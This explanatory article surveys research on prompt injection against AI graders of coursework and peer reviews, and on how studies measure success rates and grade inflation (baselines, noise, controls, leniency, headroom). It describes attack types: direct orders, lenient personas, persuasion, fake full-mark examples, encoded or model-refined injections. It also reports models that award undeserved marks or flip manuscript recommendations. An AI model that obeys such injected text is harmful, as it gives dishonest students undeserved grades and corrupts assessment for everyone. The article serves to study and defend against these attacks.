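# Measuring grade inflation caused by prompt injection against AI graders

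## What is prompt injection against an AI grader?

An AI grader is a large language model (the kind of program that runs ChatGPT) that scores a student's work against a marking guide, or rubric. Prompt injection against an AI grader means placing text in the student's work that the model follows as an instruction, usually to award marks that the answer does not deserve. The text may be visible, for instance in a code comment, or the student may format it so that a teacher who opens the file does not see it. Most research on the subject dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it measures how often an injection changes a grade, how many marks it adds, and how much harm the wrong grade does.

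The term "prompt injection" comes from computer security. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, dates it to 2022 and gives an example close to grading. A recruiter's software instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction. With an AI grader, the injected instruction would be in the coursework.

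### From submission to score

*When AI Is Fooled* (Milani, Franzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university teacher grades with a general-purpose chatbot. Students upload their exam answers to an e-learning platform. The teacher downloads the files and writes a request with the evaluation criteria, the exam question, a sample answer and the range of marks for each criterion. The teacher then attaches the files, and the model returns a mark for each criterion, an overall mark and short justifications. Some teachers submit each file in a separate session, while others submit the whole class's files in one session, where an instruction hidden in one student's file can also affect classmates' marks.

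In research, a script usually does the copying and pasting that a teacher would do by hand. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) combined each student's program, the rubric and the general instructions into one prompt, the text that a model receives as input. The rubric had 100 marks: 10 for program format, 15 for efficient use of time, 15 for efficient use of memory, 30 for correct results on ordinary inputs and 30 for correct results on unusual ones. They told the model to return one number per heading and no explanation.

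In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write the joining step as P = f(q, a_q, a_s), where q is the question, a_q the correct solution and a_s the student's answer. The teacher controls q and a_q, and the student controls a_s. The function f joins all three into a single text, the prompt P, and the model computes the score from all of it.

Older software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a programmer can pass a user's entry to a database so that the database never executes it, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent, as David C explains, because it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, and instructions and data do not differ at that level. Developers label the parts of a prompt to show who wrote each one, and they train models to give some parts priority. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and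 Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models judge who is speaking by the style of a passage more than by its label. A sentence in a student's answer that sounds like a grading instruction can therefore work as one. Whether it overrides the teacher's instructions depends on the model and the wording, so researchers have to measure it.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) defines prompt injection broadly enough to include inadvertent instructions. A pupil who writes a speech full of imperatives could in principle produce one, though the paper's experiments concern deliberate attempts.

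Computer programs give an attacker an especially convenient place to write. A compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, discards comments and treats the names of variables as arbitrary symbols. A language model processes both as meaningful text. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *The Compliance Paradox*, define the attack surface as the difference between the two views:

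S = V_LLM(x) \ V_comp(x)

Here x is the program, V_LLM(x) is the information the model extracts from it, and V_comp(x) is the information the compiler extracts. S is the information in V_LLM(x) that is not in V_comp(x). The study's rules allowed changes only to S, and the altered program still had to compile and give the same output for every input.

Because the program must behave exactly as before, it deserves the same marks for correctness, so any systematic rise in those marks must come from the added text. Marks for format are slightly less reliable evidence, since strange variable names make a program harder to read. Essays don't allow this check, because an injected sentence that a human grader can see becomes part of the essay, and the grader may well deduct marks for it.

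### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak usually means getting a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to using the two terms interchangeably. In Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on top of a model and depends on that application joining trusted text to untrusted text. An AI grader is such an application because it joins the teacher's trusted rubric to the student's untrusted answer.

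By these definitions, an attack on a grader is prompt injection but generally not a jailbreak, because a high mark is not forbidden content. Li and colleagues make the same distinction in *GradingAttack*, where the attacker wants a particular grade and nothing in the reply looks harmful. Anyone can recognize a successful jailbreak by reading the output, but an inflated mark can only be detected by comparing it with another mark for the same work, because a 90 looks the same whether or not the student earned it.

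Papers on AI grading do not consistently distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. *How to Trick Your AI TA* calls its subject "academic jailbreaking" and reports a "jailbreak success rate", but in it Sahoo and colleagues also describe their work as adapting prompt injection strategies. In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) classify as prompt injection several methods that other researchers devised as jailbreaks. This makes sense because a procedure that repeatedly rewrites a text until a model complies works just as well when the goal is a higher mark. The terms also overlap in security practice, where OWASP, a body that ranks software vulnerabilities, counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, according to Real Python. A "jailbreak success rate" in a paper on grading therefore nearly always means the success rate of an injection.

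### The true, clean and attacked scores

Suppose a program fails most of its tests and deserves 30 marks out of 100, where 50 is a pass. An AI grader gives it 35. The student then adds an injection in a comment, changes nothing else, and the same grader gives it 90.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True score | The mark the work deserves under the rubric, usually set by human graders or by running tests | 30 |
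| Clean score | The mark the AI grader gives the work without an injection | 35 |
| Attacked score | The mark the same AI grader gives the same work with the injection added | 90 |

The student ends up with 60 undeserved marks, but the injection accounts for only 55 of them. Those 55 marks are the injection effect, which is the attacked score minus the clean score. The other 5 are grader leniency, which is the clean score minus the true score, and the student would have received them without cheating. Leniency can also be negative. If the grader had been harsh and given the untouched program 20, the injection effect would be 70, although the student would still be only 60 marks above what the work deserves.

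*The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo et al.) writes the clean score as f(x, r) and the attacked score as f(x ⊕ φ, r), where f is the grader, x the program, r the rubric and φ the injected text. The grader produces both scores, so a researcher can obtain them for any set of coursework by grading it twice. The true score has to come from people or tests, which takes more effort. Papers do not always label the clean and true scores as one would expect. For example, the severity formula in *The Compliance Paradox* has a term called y_true, but its value is the clean score, f(x, r).

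### Earlier ways to fool automatic scorers

Students gamed automatic graders well before those graders could be given instructions. In 2020 a parent named Simmons found a way to beat the short-answer grading on Edgenuity, a US online-teaching platform. The Independent reported that two full sentences followed by a string of likely keywords earned 100% on every assignment. Other students got perfect marks by copying the question into the answer box, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. More than 20,000 US schools were using the platform, though short answers were only a small part of the work.

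Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested more sophisticated scorers, which had been trained on thousands of graded answers. They generated 25,000 worthless answers, some by stringing together random characters, some by listing nouns on the topic, and some by shuffling the words of correct answers. One scorer gave zero to about 77% of them and the other to only 53%. Each scorer accepted more than 90% of the random-character strings on its worst question. The reason was that one of the scorers had learned to reward certain pairs of letters, such as "kg", that are common in correct science answers.

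In the same year, in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing used a computer search to find short nonsense phrases that would make a grader mark a wrong answer correct when a student put them in front of it. The grader was built on BERT, an earlier language model that classifies text and takes no instructions. On questions absent from its training data, the grader marked 27.4% of wrong answers correct without any added phrase, and the best two-word phrase raised that to 37.5%. They calculated that a student who knows a fifth of the answers and puts the phrase in front of the rest can expect to score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 50%, enough to pass an exam with a 50% pass mark.

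Humans can easily spot a nonsense phrase, so in *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) instead inserted adjectives and adverbs at natural places in wrong answers. Adding a single adverb got one wrong answer, about why a seed's root grows first, marked correct. Across their tests, the accuracy of two automatic graders fell by 10 to 22 percentage points. Human graders found the altered answers less natural but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) describes a pilot in which 20 candidate test-takers and 3 experts tried to fool deployed essay scorers with generated nonsense, invented words, repetition and fragments of the question.

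Each of these tricks had to use a feature that the scorer had learned to associate with good answers. The feature could be a string of letters that, to a human, might look nothing like a good answer. Finding such a feature took trial and error or a computer search, and the phrase that worked best on one BERT grader was not the best on another.

With large language models, the added text no longer has to resemble a good answer, either to a person or to a machine. Teachers like these models because they can state the marking criteria in ordinary language without first collecting thousands of graded answers, but a student can state different criteria in the same way. In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li and colleagues model the attacker as a student who doesn't know the grading model, the rubric or the questions, and who attaches one prepared text to every answer. The text can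 also specify the result. Milani and colleagues tested injections that aimed for a pass and others that aimed for the top quarter of the grade range.

A first demonstration came in December 2023, outside education. In *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, Lermen and Kvapil (2023) added instructions to answers that one model had written and another model was grading. On a ten-item set in which the grader scored jokes from 1 to 5, an instruction to score highly raised the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave from 2.9 to 4.1. GPT-4 disregarded that instruction (its average was 2.1 without it and 2.0 with it) but gave all ten items a 5 when the injection was worded differently. Ten items are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a grader that resists one wording may still follow another. Lermen and Kvapil remarked that the effect could also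 matter when people take a test knowing that a model is grading them.

### What the injected text attempts

Later studies have tried dozens of techniques. *The Compliance Paradox* alone lists 17. Most of them attempt one of four things.

- A direct order tells the grader to set the rubric aside and award a certain mark. Variants supply a replacement rubric, question or reference answer, or dictate the form of the reply so that only a high score fits.
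- A false persona gives the model a new role, such as a lenient teacher who puts encouragement ahead of accuracy.
- Persuasion argues for the marks. The text may claim that the program passed all its tests, appeal to fairness or to what teaching assistants normally do, or flatter the grader.
- Fabricated grading examples imitate the sample answers that some teachers include to calibrate a grader. Every sample carries full marks whatever its quality, and the model continues the pattern. Li and colleagues used 32 such samples at a time.

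An attacker can disguise any of these, for example by splitting the message into fragments, translating it or encoding it. The attacker can also have a second language model draft the text, revise it over several rounds and keep the version that gets the most marks.

Persuasion fits the definition of prompt injection least well, because it can also work on human graders. A human grader would disregard a student's order to ignore the rubric, knowing that students do not set the marking criteria. But a tired teaching assistant who did not run the program might well believe a false claim that every test passed. A study that averages results for orders and persuasion therefore mixes two weaknesses: following instructions from someone with no authority to give them, and believing a claim without checking it.

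## When does an attack count as a success?

A success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Four papers on AI grading report a success rate, but each defines success differently. To compare the definitions, let T be an answer's true score, C its clean score and A its attacked score, all out of 100.

### Four definitions

In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo and colleagues compare the attacked score with the mark that the rubric justifies. An attack succeeds if

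A − T > 15

The paper's 15% threshold "relative to the rubric-defined ground truth" is ambiguous. It most likely means 15% of the total marks, as it does in the same group's next paper. If it means 15% of the true score, an attack on a program that deserves 10 marks needs to add only 1.5 to succeed, and an attack on a program that deserves 0 succeeds if it adds any marks.

That next paper, *The Compliance Paradox*, has the same threshold but a different baseline:

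A − C > 15

Sahoo and colleagues call the resulting rate the "decoupling probability", because they take such a large gain as a sign that the mark no longer depends on the code. They say the threshold filters out small random changes and that 15 marks are enough to matter to a student, for instance by turning a fail into a pass. Their formula requires a gain of more than 15 marks, but an appendix gives the threshold as 15 or more. The difference could change the results, because two of the rubric's five headings are worth exactly 15 marks each.

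In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li and colleagues drop the threshold:

A − C > 0

Success is defined from the point of view of the student, who wants a higher mark. The average gain is also reported, but a few very successful attacks can dominate it, while the success rate shows the share of answers on which the injection works.

The fourth rule, from *GradingAttack*, is for graders that return only a verdict, right or wrong. The attacker chooses a target verdict, and the success rate is the share of the grader's responses that contain it. Success doesn't depend on the clean verdict, so an attack on a wrong answer succeeds even if the grader would have marked that answer right anyway. Li and colleagues also report how far each attack raised the share of wrong answers marked right, and these figures are lower. On maths problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, a role-play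 injection had a success rate of around 50% but raised that share by only a little over 35 percentage points.

The target verdict can also be "wrong". In one experiment, the attacker turned some right answers wrong as well as some wrong answers right, so that the grader's overall accuracy would change less and a teacher would be less likely to notice. Both kinds of change were successes, although no student wants the first kind for their own work. The paper also has a "camouflage attack score" that combines success with stealth:

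CAS = √(success rate) × B(π)

Here π is the grader's accuracy after the attack divided by its accuracy before (capped at 0.99), and B is the density of a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5. This density is U-shaped and symmetric, so B(0.1) equals B(0.9). An attack that leaves the grader with 10% of its original accuracy therefore gets the same credit for stealth as one that leaves it with 90%, which makes the score hard to trust for very disruptive attacks.

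### One batch, four success rates

This example uses ten invented answers that all deserve to fail, with a pass mark of 50. The attacker wants a verdict of "right", which means the grader gave the answer 50 marks or more. Answer 1 is the program from the previous section's example.

| Answer | True | Clean | Attacked | More than 15 above true | More than 15 above clean | Any gain over clean | Verdict "right" |
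|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 35 | 90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 42 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 58 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | 42 | 52 | 55 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | 35 | 15 | 40 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 15 | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | 25 | 45 | 45 | yes | no | no | no |
| 8 | 40 | 55 | 50 | no | no | no | yes |
| 9 | 45 | 50 | 52 | no | no | yes | yes |
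| 10 | 30 | 30 | 28 | no | no | no | no |
| **Success rate** | | | | **40%** | **20%** | **60%** | **50%** |

The same attack on the same grader has a success rate between 20% and 60%, depending on the rule, and only answer 1 is a success under every rule. Answers 2, 3 and 7 are successes against the true score even though the injection added at most two marks, because the grader had already scored them 20 marks too high. The injection added 25 marks to answer 5, but the grader had originally scored it 20 marks too low, so it ended up only 5 marks above the true score. Four of the five "right" verdicts were already "right" before the attack, so a rule that required the verdict to change would give a success rate of 10%. If the 15% in the first rule means 15% of the true score, the success rate under that rule rises from 40% to 80%.

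The true score is the right baseline for measuring whether students get marks they don't deserve. The clean score is better for measuring how vulnerable a grader is to injection, because comparing against it excludes the grader's leniency. But the clean score comes from a single grading, and a second grading of the same work might have given a different score.

### How often regrading alone would count

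Suppose a researcher grades the same untouched answer twice and subtracts the first mark from the second. Over many answers, these differences average about zero, with some standard deviation σ. If they follow a normal distribution, the share of regradings that pass a 15-mark threshold with no attack at all is

P = 1 − Φ(15/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 20 marks, P is about 23%. If σ is 10 marks, it is about 7%, and at 5 marks it is close to 0.1%. A difference between two gradings varies more than one grading does, by a factor of √2, so a σ of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 marks in a single grading, and a σ of 10 to about 7.

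The any-gain rule has no threshold, so it counts any increase in the mark as a success, however small. If a grader changes its mark 60% of the time when regrading the same work, and rises are as common as falls, then 30% of regradings count as successes even without an attack.

Real graders vary widely in how noisy they are. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exams four times each, and 94.7% of the students got the same pass/fail result every time. But only 49% got the same total every time, so the any-gain rule would still produce false successes. *Explain Your Code* (2026) tested an AI examiner that questions students about their programs. When the grader marked the same transcript repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 for a separate model that reviewed the code.

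Other studies found that AI graders can give the same work different scores when they grade it again. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded 23 students' programming notebooks five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same score every time, but GPT-5 did so for only 13.0%. GPT-5 Mini had the widest spread, with one student's scores differing by 6.5 points. Graders that work in many steps can also be noisier, because each step adds chance variation. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that a multi-step grader was much less consistent than graders that call the model once or twice.

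Researchers often try to remove noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero, but some noise can remain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated essay gradings to temperature, depending on the model. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked 60 essays six times at temperature zero, and only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs. Marks for most other kinds of question barely changed between runs.

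One appendix of *The Compliance Paradox* states that temperature zero ensures that any change in the score comes from the injection, but another accepts that marks can fluctuate even at that setting and gives this as a reason for the threshold. The second position fits the physics results better. In a worked example, Sahoo and colleagues also treat a rise from 85 to 95 as ordinary noise. If the difference between two gradings had a standard deviation of ten marks, about 7% of answers with no injection would pass their threshold. This would barely affect the highest success rates in the paper, which exceed 95%, but it would matter for a rate of 20%.

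### Successes without higher marks

If noise or grader leniency contributes much to a success rate, some attacks should have a substantial success rate without raising marks on average. Readers can check this in the results table of *How to Trick Your AI TA*, which gives the success rate and the average change in marks for 17 types of attack on six models.

Two of the 17 attacks clearly work. Role play, which gives the grader a lenient persona, succeeded 88% of the time and left marks 51 points above the true score on average. "Disguised intent", which presents the request for marks as part of a research study, succeeded 47% of the time and left them 19 points above. When the table's figures for the other 15 are averaged, about 25.6% of attempts counted as successes, even though marks ended up about 0.9 points below the true score. The most striking case is information-based persuasion, such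 as a false claim that the program passed all its tests. It succeeded 11.75% of the time, but marks came out 12 points too low on average.

A wide spread of marks would produce this pattern. A normal distribution centred on −0.9 has 25.6% of its values above 15 if its standard deviation is about 24 marks. With that standard deviation, the expected success rate for information-based persuasion is 13%, close to the actual 11.75%. For relationship-based persuasion, which flatters the grader and left marks 5.8 points too high, the expected rate is 35% and the actual rate was 34.56%. The success rates of these weaker attacks are therefore roughly what shifting a wide distribution a few marks up or down would produce.

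Noise and grader leniency could both cause the spread. Sahoo and colleagues measured success against the true score, so any answer that a model overmarks by more than 15 marks counts as a success, even without an injection. A model can also be generous with some programs and harsh with others, which widens the spread without moving the average. The repeated gradings in *Explain Your Code* varied far less than this, so disagreement with the true scores is probably a larger cause than noise, although the six models include small ones that may be noisier. The injections may also have raised some scores and lowered others. The models graded the unmodified programs too, so Sahoo and colleagues could count how many of those scores were more than 15 marks above the true score, but the table doesn't include this figure.

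Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Nearly all the percentages for individual models in the table are multiples of 1/122, which suggests that each comes from about 122 programs. With a sample that size, a 25% success rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between attack types may be due to chance.

Leniency can't explain a similar pattern in *The Compliance Paradox*, because its baseline is the clean score. With the role-play attack, 29.5% of the programs that GPT-5 Mini graded gained more than 15 marks. But the paper's severity index, which by its formula can't be lower than the average mark change, was 0.6. The remaining programs must therefore have lost at least 5.4 marks on average. Either the marks moved a lot in both directions by chance, or GPT-5 Mini marked some programs down because of the injection. Chance is plausible, because *Beyond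 Unit Tests* found GPT-5 Mini the least stable of its four models. It also reports that the GPT-5 models it used don't accept a temperature below 1, so the temperature of zero set in *The Compliance Paradox* may not have applied to this model.

The any-gain rule produces the same kind of result. On one set of short answers in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, an injection refined by a second model raised GPT-5 Mini's marks 28.8% of the time, but the average gain was only 3% of the scale and not statistically significant (p = 0.096). On another set, an injection written by hand succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 9% of answers, with an average gain of 0.4% (p = 0.589). Li and colleagues report the success rate, average gain and p-value together, so readers can see which success rates to doubt.

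Studies of AI peer review, where a model judges scientific manuscripts instead of coursework, show how the choice of papers can worsen the effect of noise. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) uses two rules for success, any rise in the score and a rise to 8 or more, and applies them only to papers with a clean score below 8. This restriction makes sense because a paper that already scores high has little room to rise. But some papers will have scored below 8 by bad luck, and these would tend to score higher on a second review even without an injection. A researcher can avoid this problem by using one clean review to select the papers and another as the baseline.

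In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had four models each recommend whether to accept or reject 180 medical manuscripts. When they hid an instruction to recommend the opposite, 84.4% of the recommendations changed. Each model reviewed each manuscript only once per condition, so the study can't show how many recommendations would have changed without it.

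How much chance variation between reviews matters depends on the direction of the change. Claude Opus 4 initially accepted 148 of the 180 manuscripts, or 82%. In the extreme case where its recommendations had nothing to do with the manuscripts, a second review would accept 82% of those it had rejected. That is more than the 47% that changed after a hidden instruction to accept, so the 47% is weak evidence that the instruction worked. In the other direction, chance could turn at most about 18% of acceptances into rejections, but 59% changed. DeepSeek-V3 initially accepted 177 manuscripts and rejected all of them after the injection, which chance can't explain.

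### Controls and what they cost

The easiest control needs no new data. *MMReview* (2025), another study of AI peer review, reports the share of scores that fell after an injection as well as the share that rose. If noise is symmetrical, it causes falls of more than 15 marks as often as rises of more than 15, so the difference between the two shares estimates the effect of the attack. The estimate is too low if some models lower scores in response to the injection, or if many scores are too close to zero to fall by 15 marks.

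To measure noise directly, the researcher can grade every answer twice without an attack and apply the success rule to the two clean scores. This gives the success rate that regrading alone produces. In a study with 17 attacks, it takes 19 gradings per answer instead of 18. If the success rule is based on the true score, one clean grading is enough, because the researcher compares the clean score with the true score, and the resulting control rate includes leniency as well as noise.

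A placebo control tests whether adding text changes the mark regardless of what the text says. The researcher adds harmless text of the same length as the injection, in the same place, and regrades the work. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), restating the scenario from the question made answers 77% longer and had practically no effect on an AI grader's average score. But repeating the student's own answer lowered scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it would not be a neutral placebo. If each of the 17 attacks needs its own matching placebo, the number of gradings per answer rises from 18 to 35. Some placebos are also hard to write, such as one that matches an injection made up of 32 invented grading examples.

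Repeated grading reduces the noise. If a researcher grades the clean and attacked versions k times each and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks by a factor of √k. If the standard deviation is 20 marks with one grading of each version, four gradings of each reduce it to 10, and the share of false successes falls from 23% to 7%. With ten gradings of each, the share is just under 1%.

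Two studies repeated their gradings both with and without an injection. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, had each model grade 144 papers ten times without an injection and ten times with each of six injections, for roughly 40,000 gradings in total. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, repeated each condition 30 times. Without the injection, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores averaged 2.50 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.50. With it, every score was 5, so the injection clearly worked.

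Grading the same work several times and averaging the marks doesn't remove leniency, and *LLM Judges as Raters* warns that it only makes a biased estimate more precise. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), averaging several gradings of software engineering coursework gave a worse result on one measure than any single grading did. An average also measures something slightly different from what a student receives, which is normally the mark from one grading, even if that mark is high or low by chance.

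Repetition can inflate a success rate if the researcher counts the best result instead of the average. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent a model 160 harmful requests with no jailbreak added, 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also counted the best of about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%. With a grader, suppose noise gives each attempt an independent 7% chance of passing the threshold. An answer then has about an even chance of at least one false success in ten attempts. Trying many injections and keeping the best can inflate the rate in the same way. Li and colleagues avoided this by refining their injection on 20 answers to other questions and then measuring it on new answers.

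Once a study has a control rate, it can correct the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a measured success rate when the success rule makes mistakes:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

α is the share of answers on which the injection really works, TPR is the share of those that the rule counts as successes, and FPR is the share of the other answers that it counts by mistake. The control rate estimates FPR. If the measured rate is 40%, the control rate is 23% and the rule catches every real success, then α = (0.40 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23), or about 22%. Subtracting the control rate from the measured rate gives 17%, which is a little low because it leaves out the answers on which the injection works but noise alone would also have produced a success.

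Each grader needs its own control rate. If two graders are both immune to an injection, but σ is 20 marks for one and 10 for the other, their measured success rates will be 23% and 7%, and the first will look three times as vulnerable. The correction also requires a larger sample, because the control rate has its own sampling error. With 122 answers in each group, the difference between 40% and 23% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many answers.

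## How is the size of the grade inflation measured?

Researchers measure the size of the inflation by subtracting one score from another for each answer and averaging the differences. A success rate doesn't measure size, because a gain of 16 marks and a gain of 60 marks each count as one success. Three papers on AI grading average score differences, each with its own formula. As before, T, C and A are an answer's true, clean and attacked scores, and N is the number of answers.

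### Three formulas

In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo and colleagues average the distance from the true score and call the result score inflation:

ΔScore = (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Tᵢ)

In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo and colleagues subtract the clean score instead and call the result the mean adversarial score divergence:

D = (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Cᵢ)

Li and colleagues also subtract the clean score, but their questions have different marking scales. They therefore divide each gain by the question's score range R, which is the distance between its lowest and highest possible marks:

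ASI = (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Cᵢ)/Rᵢ

The average score improvement (ASI) is the average of the marks gained on each answer, as a percentage of the marks available for that answer. One extra mark on a 2-mark question counts as 50%, the same as 50 extra marks on a 100-mark essay. Because every answer has equal weight, the ASI is not the percentage by which a student's exam total rises. Suppose an exam has a 2-mark question and an 18-mark essay, and an injection adds one mark to the first and nothing to the second. The ASI is 25%, but the student's total rises by one mark out of the 20 available, or 5%.

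The average gain can still distinguish between attacks when their success rates are all 100%. In Li and colleagues' results, a hand-written injection had a 100% success rate against Llama-3.1-8B on all four sets of answers, but the average gain ranged from 40% to 83% of the scale.

### Separating the injection from the grader's leniency

The first two formulas are linked by a simple identity. Adding and subtracting the clean score gives

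A − T = (A − C) + (C − T)

The first bracket is the injection effect and the second is grader leniency. The identity also holds for averages, so mean inflation from the true score equals the mean injection effect plus mean leniency. It doesn't hold for medians or success rates.

Suppose a set of programs deserves 40 marks on average. A lenient grader gives them 48 without an injection and 52 with one. The second grade is inflated by 12 marks, of which the injection caused 4. A harsh grader gives the same programs 30 without the injection and 42 with it, so the injection added 12 marks, although the final grade is only 2 marks above what the programs deserve.

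| Grader | True | Clean | Attacked | Inflation from true score | Injection effect | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 48 | 52 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Harsh | 40 | 30 | 42 | 2 | 12 | −10 |

The lenient grader looks six times as vulnerable as the harsh one when inflation is measured from the true score, but the harsh grader is three times as vulnerable when it is measured from the clean score.

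*How to Trick Your AI TA* describes its score inflation as the uplift "caused by the adversarial variant", which fits the injection effect, but its formula subtracts the true score and so includes the model's leniency. The results still support causal comparisons between attacks. Each model graded the same programs under every attack, so its leniency is the same in all 17 averages and cancels when one is subtracted from another. On Llama 3.2, role play left marks 35 above the true score and information-based persuasion left them 24 below, so the effects of those two injections differ by 59 marks.

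Differences in leniency between models affect comparisons of their inflation. Sahoo and colleagues call Llama 3.2 the most robust of their six models because its inflation, averaged over all attacks, was only 0.11 marks, compared with 4.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a harsh grader would also have a low average. The 0.11 also comes from large positive and negative averages that almost cancel out, and attacks succeeded slightly more often on average against Llama 3.2 (30.7%) than against Gemini (28.6%).

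The role-play result is too large for leniency to explain. If most of the 15 weakest attacks had little effect on grades, their average of −0.9 roughly estimates the models' average leniency, and role play caused nearly all of the 51 marks of inflation measured for it.

In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo and colleagues justify the clean baseline on the grounds that it isolates the effect of the injection from the subjectivity of human grading. They also had experts check 500 clean scores and found a correlation of 0.92. This doesn't rule out leniency, because a grader that added eight marks to every program would still correlate perfectly with the true scores. Such leniency makes no difference to D, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how many undeserved marks the students received.

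### How AI graders mark without an attack

Times Higher Education reported in August 2026 that AI tools typically give higher average marks than human markers (*AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, 2026). The report was based on *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays under four prompting conditions, giving eight comparisons with the human marks. The human average was 66.1. Seven of the eight AI averages were higher, by up to 7.3 marks, though one of these seven differences was not significant. The eighth average was 3.6 marks lower.

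Times Higher Education also mentions a 40-mark gap between an AI grade and a human one, but that was for a single criterion, the organization of the essay. The largest difference in overall marks, in either direction, was 24.

The gap between AI and human marks depends strongly on the essay's quality, which the average doesn't show. Kay and colleagues use a statistical model to predict that the AI gives about 16 marks more than the human mark to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 13 fewer to one with a human mark of 80. The AI would therefore place the two essays about one mark apart.

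OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on psychology exams at three UK universities, describes the same pattern in a milder form. The project used 761 essays, according to the University of Cambridge. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash all marked essays several points higher than humans did when the human mark was 50, and several points lower when it was 75. On average, AI and human marks agreed at a point between the upper 50s and the low 60s. When Gemini marked 100 of the essays again, it gave identical marks 99% of the time, so noise in the AI marks can't explain the pattern. Neither special prompts nor combining the three models removed the bias.

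Some of the apparent leniency towards weak essays probably comes from errors in the human marks. Only one academic marked each essay in Kay and colleagues' study, and some of the essays marked 50 will have been marked too harshly, so even a perfect grader would score that group above 50 on average. Kay and colleagues suggest comparing AI marks with a consensus of several human markers, which would reduce the problem. In attack studies, errors in the human marks affect A − T but not A − C.

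Other graders are too harsh. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on nearly 40,000 essays by school pupils and learners of English. It measured bias as the average AI score minus the average human score, which is the same as mean leniency. The bias was negative in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The smallest deviation was 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 6 (1% of the score range), and the largest was 1.57 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (39%). Two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, are also graders that Sahoo and colleagues attacked in *The Compliance Paradox*.

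Leniency can also change when the model stays the same. When Kucia and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 120B a full rubric instead of a short instruction, its bias on one dataset shrank from −1.47 to −0.68 points. In Kay and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's marks shifted by about 11 points without any attack, from 3.6 below the humans' marks when it had only the rubric and the essay to 7.3 above them when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat.

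A researcher therefore can't correct for leniency by subtracting a figure from another study. The clean scores have to come from the same model, with the same prompt and the same work. Without them, an injection that had no effect would appear to add about 16 marks to essays like those that Kay and colleagues' human markers scored at 50.

### Headroom

An injection can't push a mark beyond the top of the scale. An answer that scores 90 out of 100 without the injection can gain only 10 marks, while one that scores 30 can gain 70. As a result, the same attack on the same grader produces a larger average gain on weak work.

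Suppose an injection always recovers 60% of the marks an answer lost. A researcher tries it on five failing answers and on five answers from an ordinary class.

| | Failing work | Ordinary class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scores | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 |
| Attacked scores | 68, 70, 72, 74, 76 | 80, 84, 88, 92, 96 |
| Average gain | 42 | 18 |
| Average headroom | 70 | 30 |
| Gain as a share of headroom | 60% | 60% |

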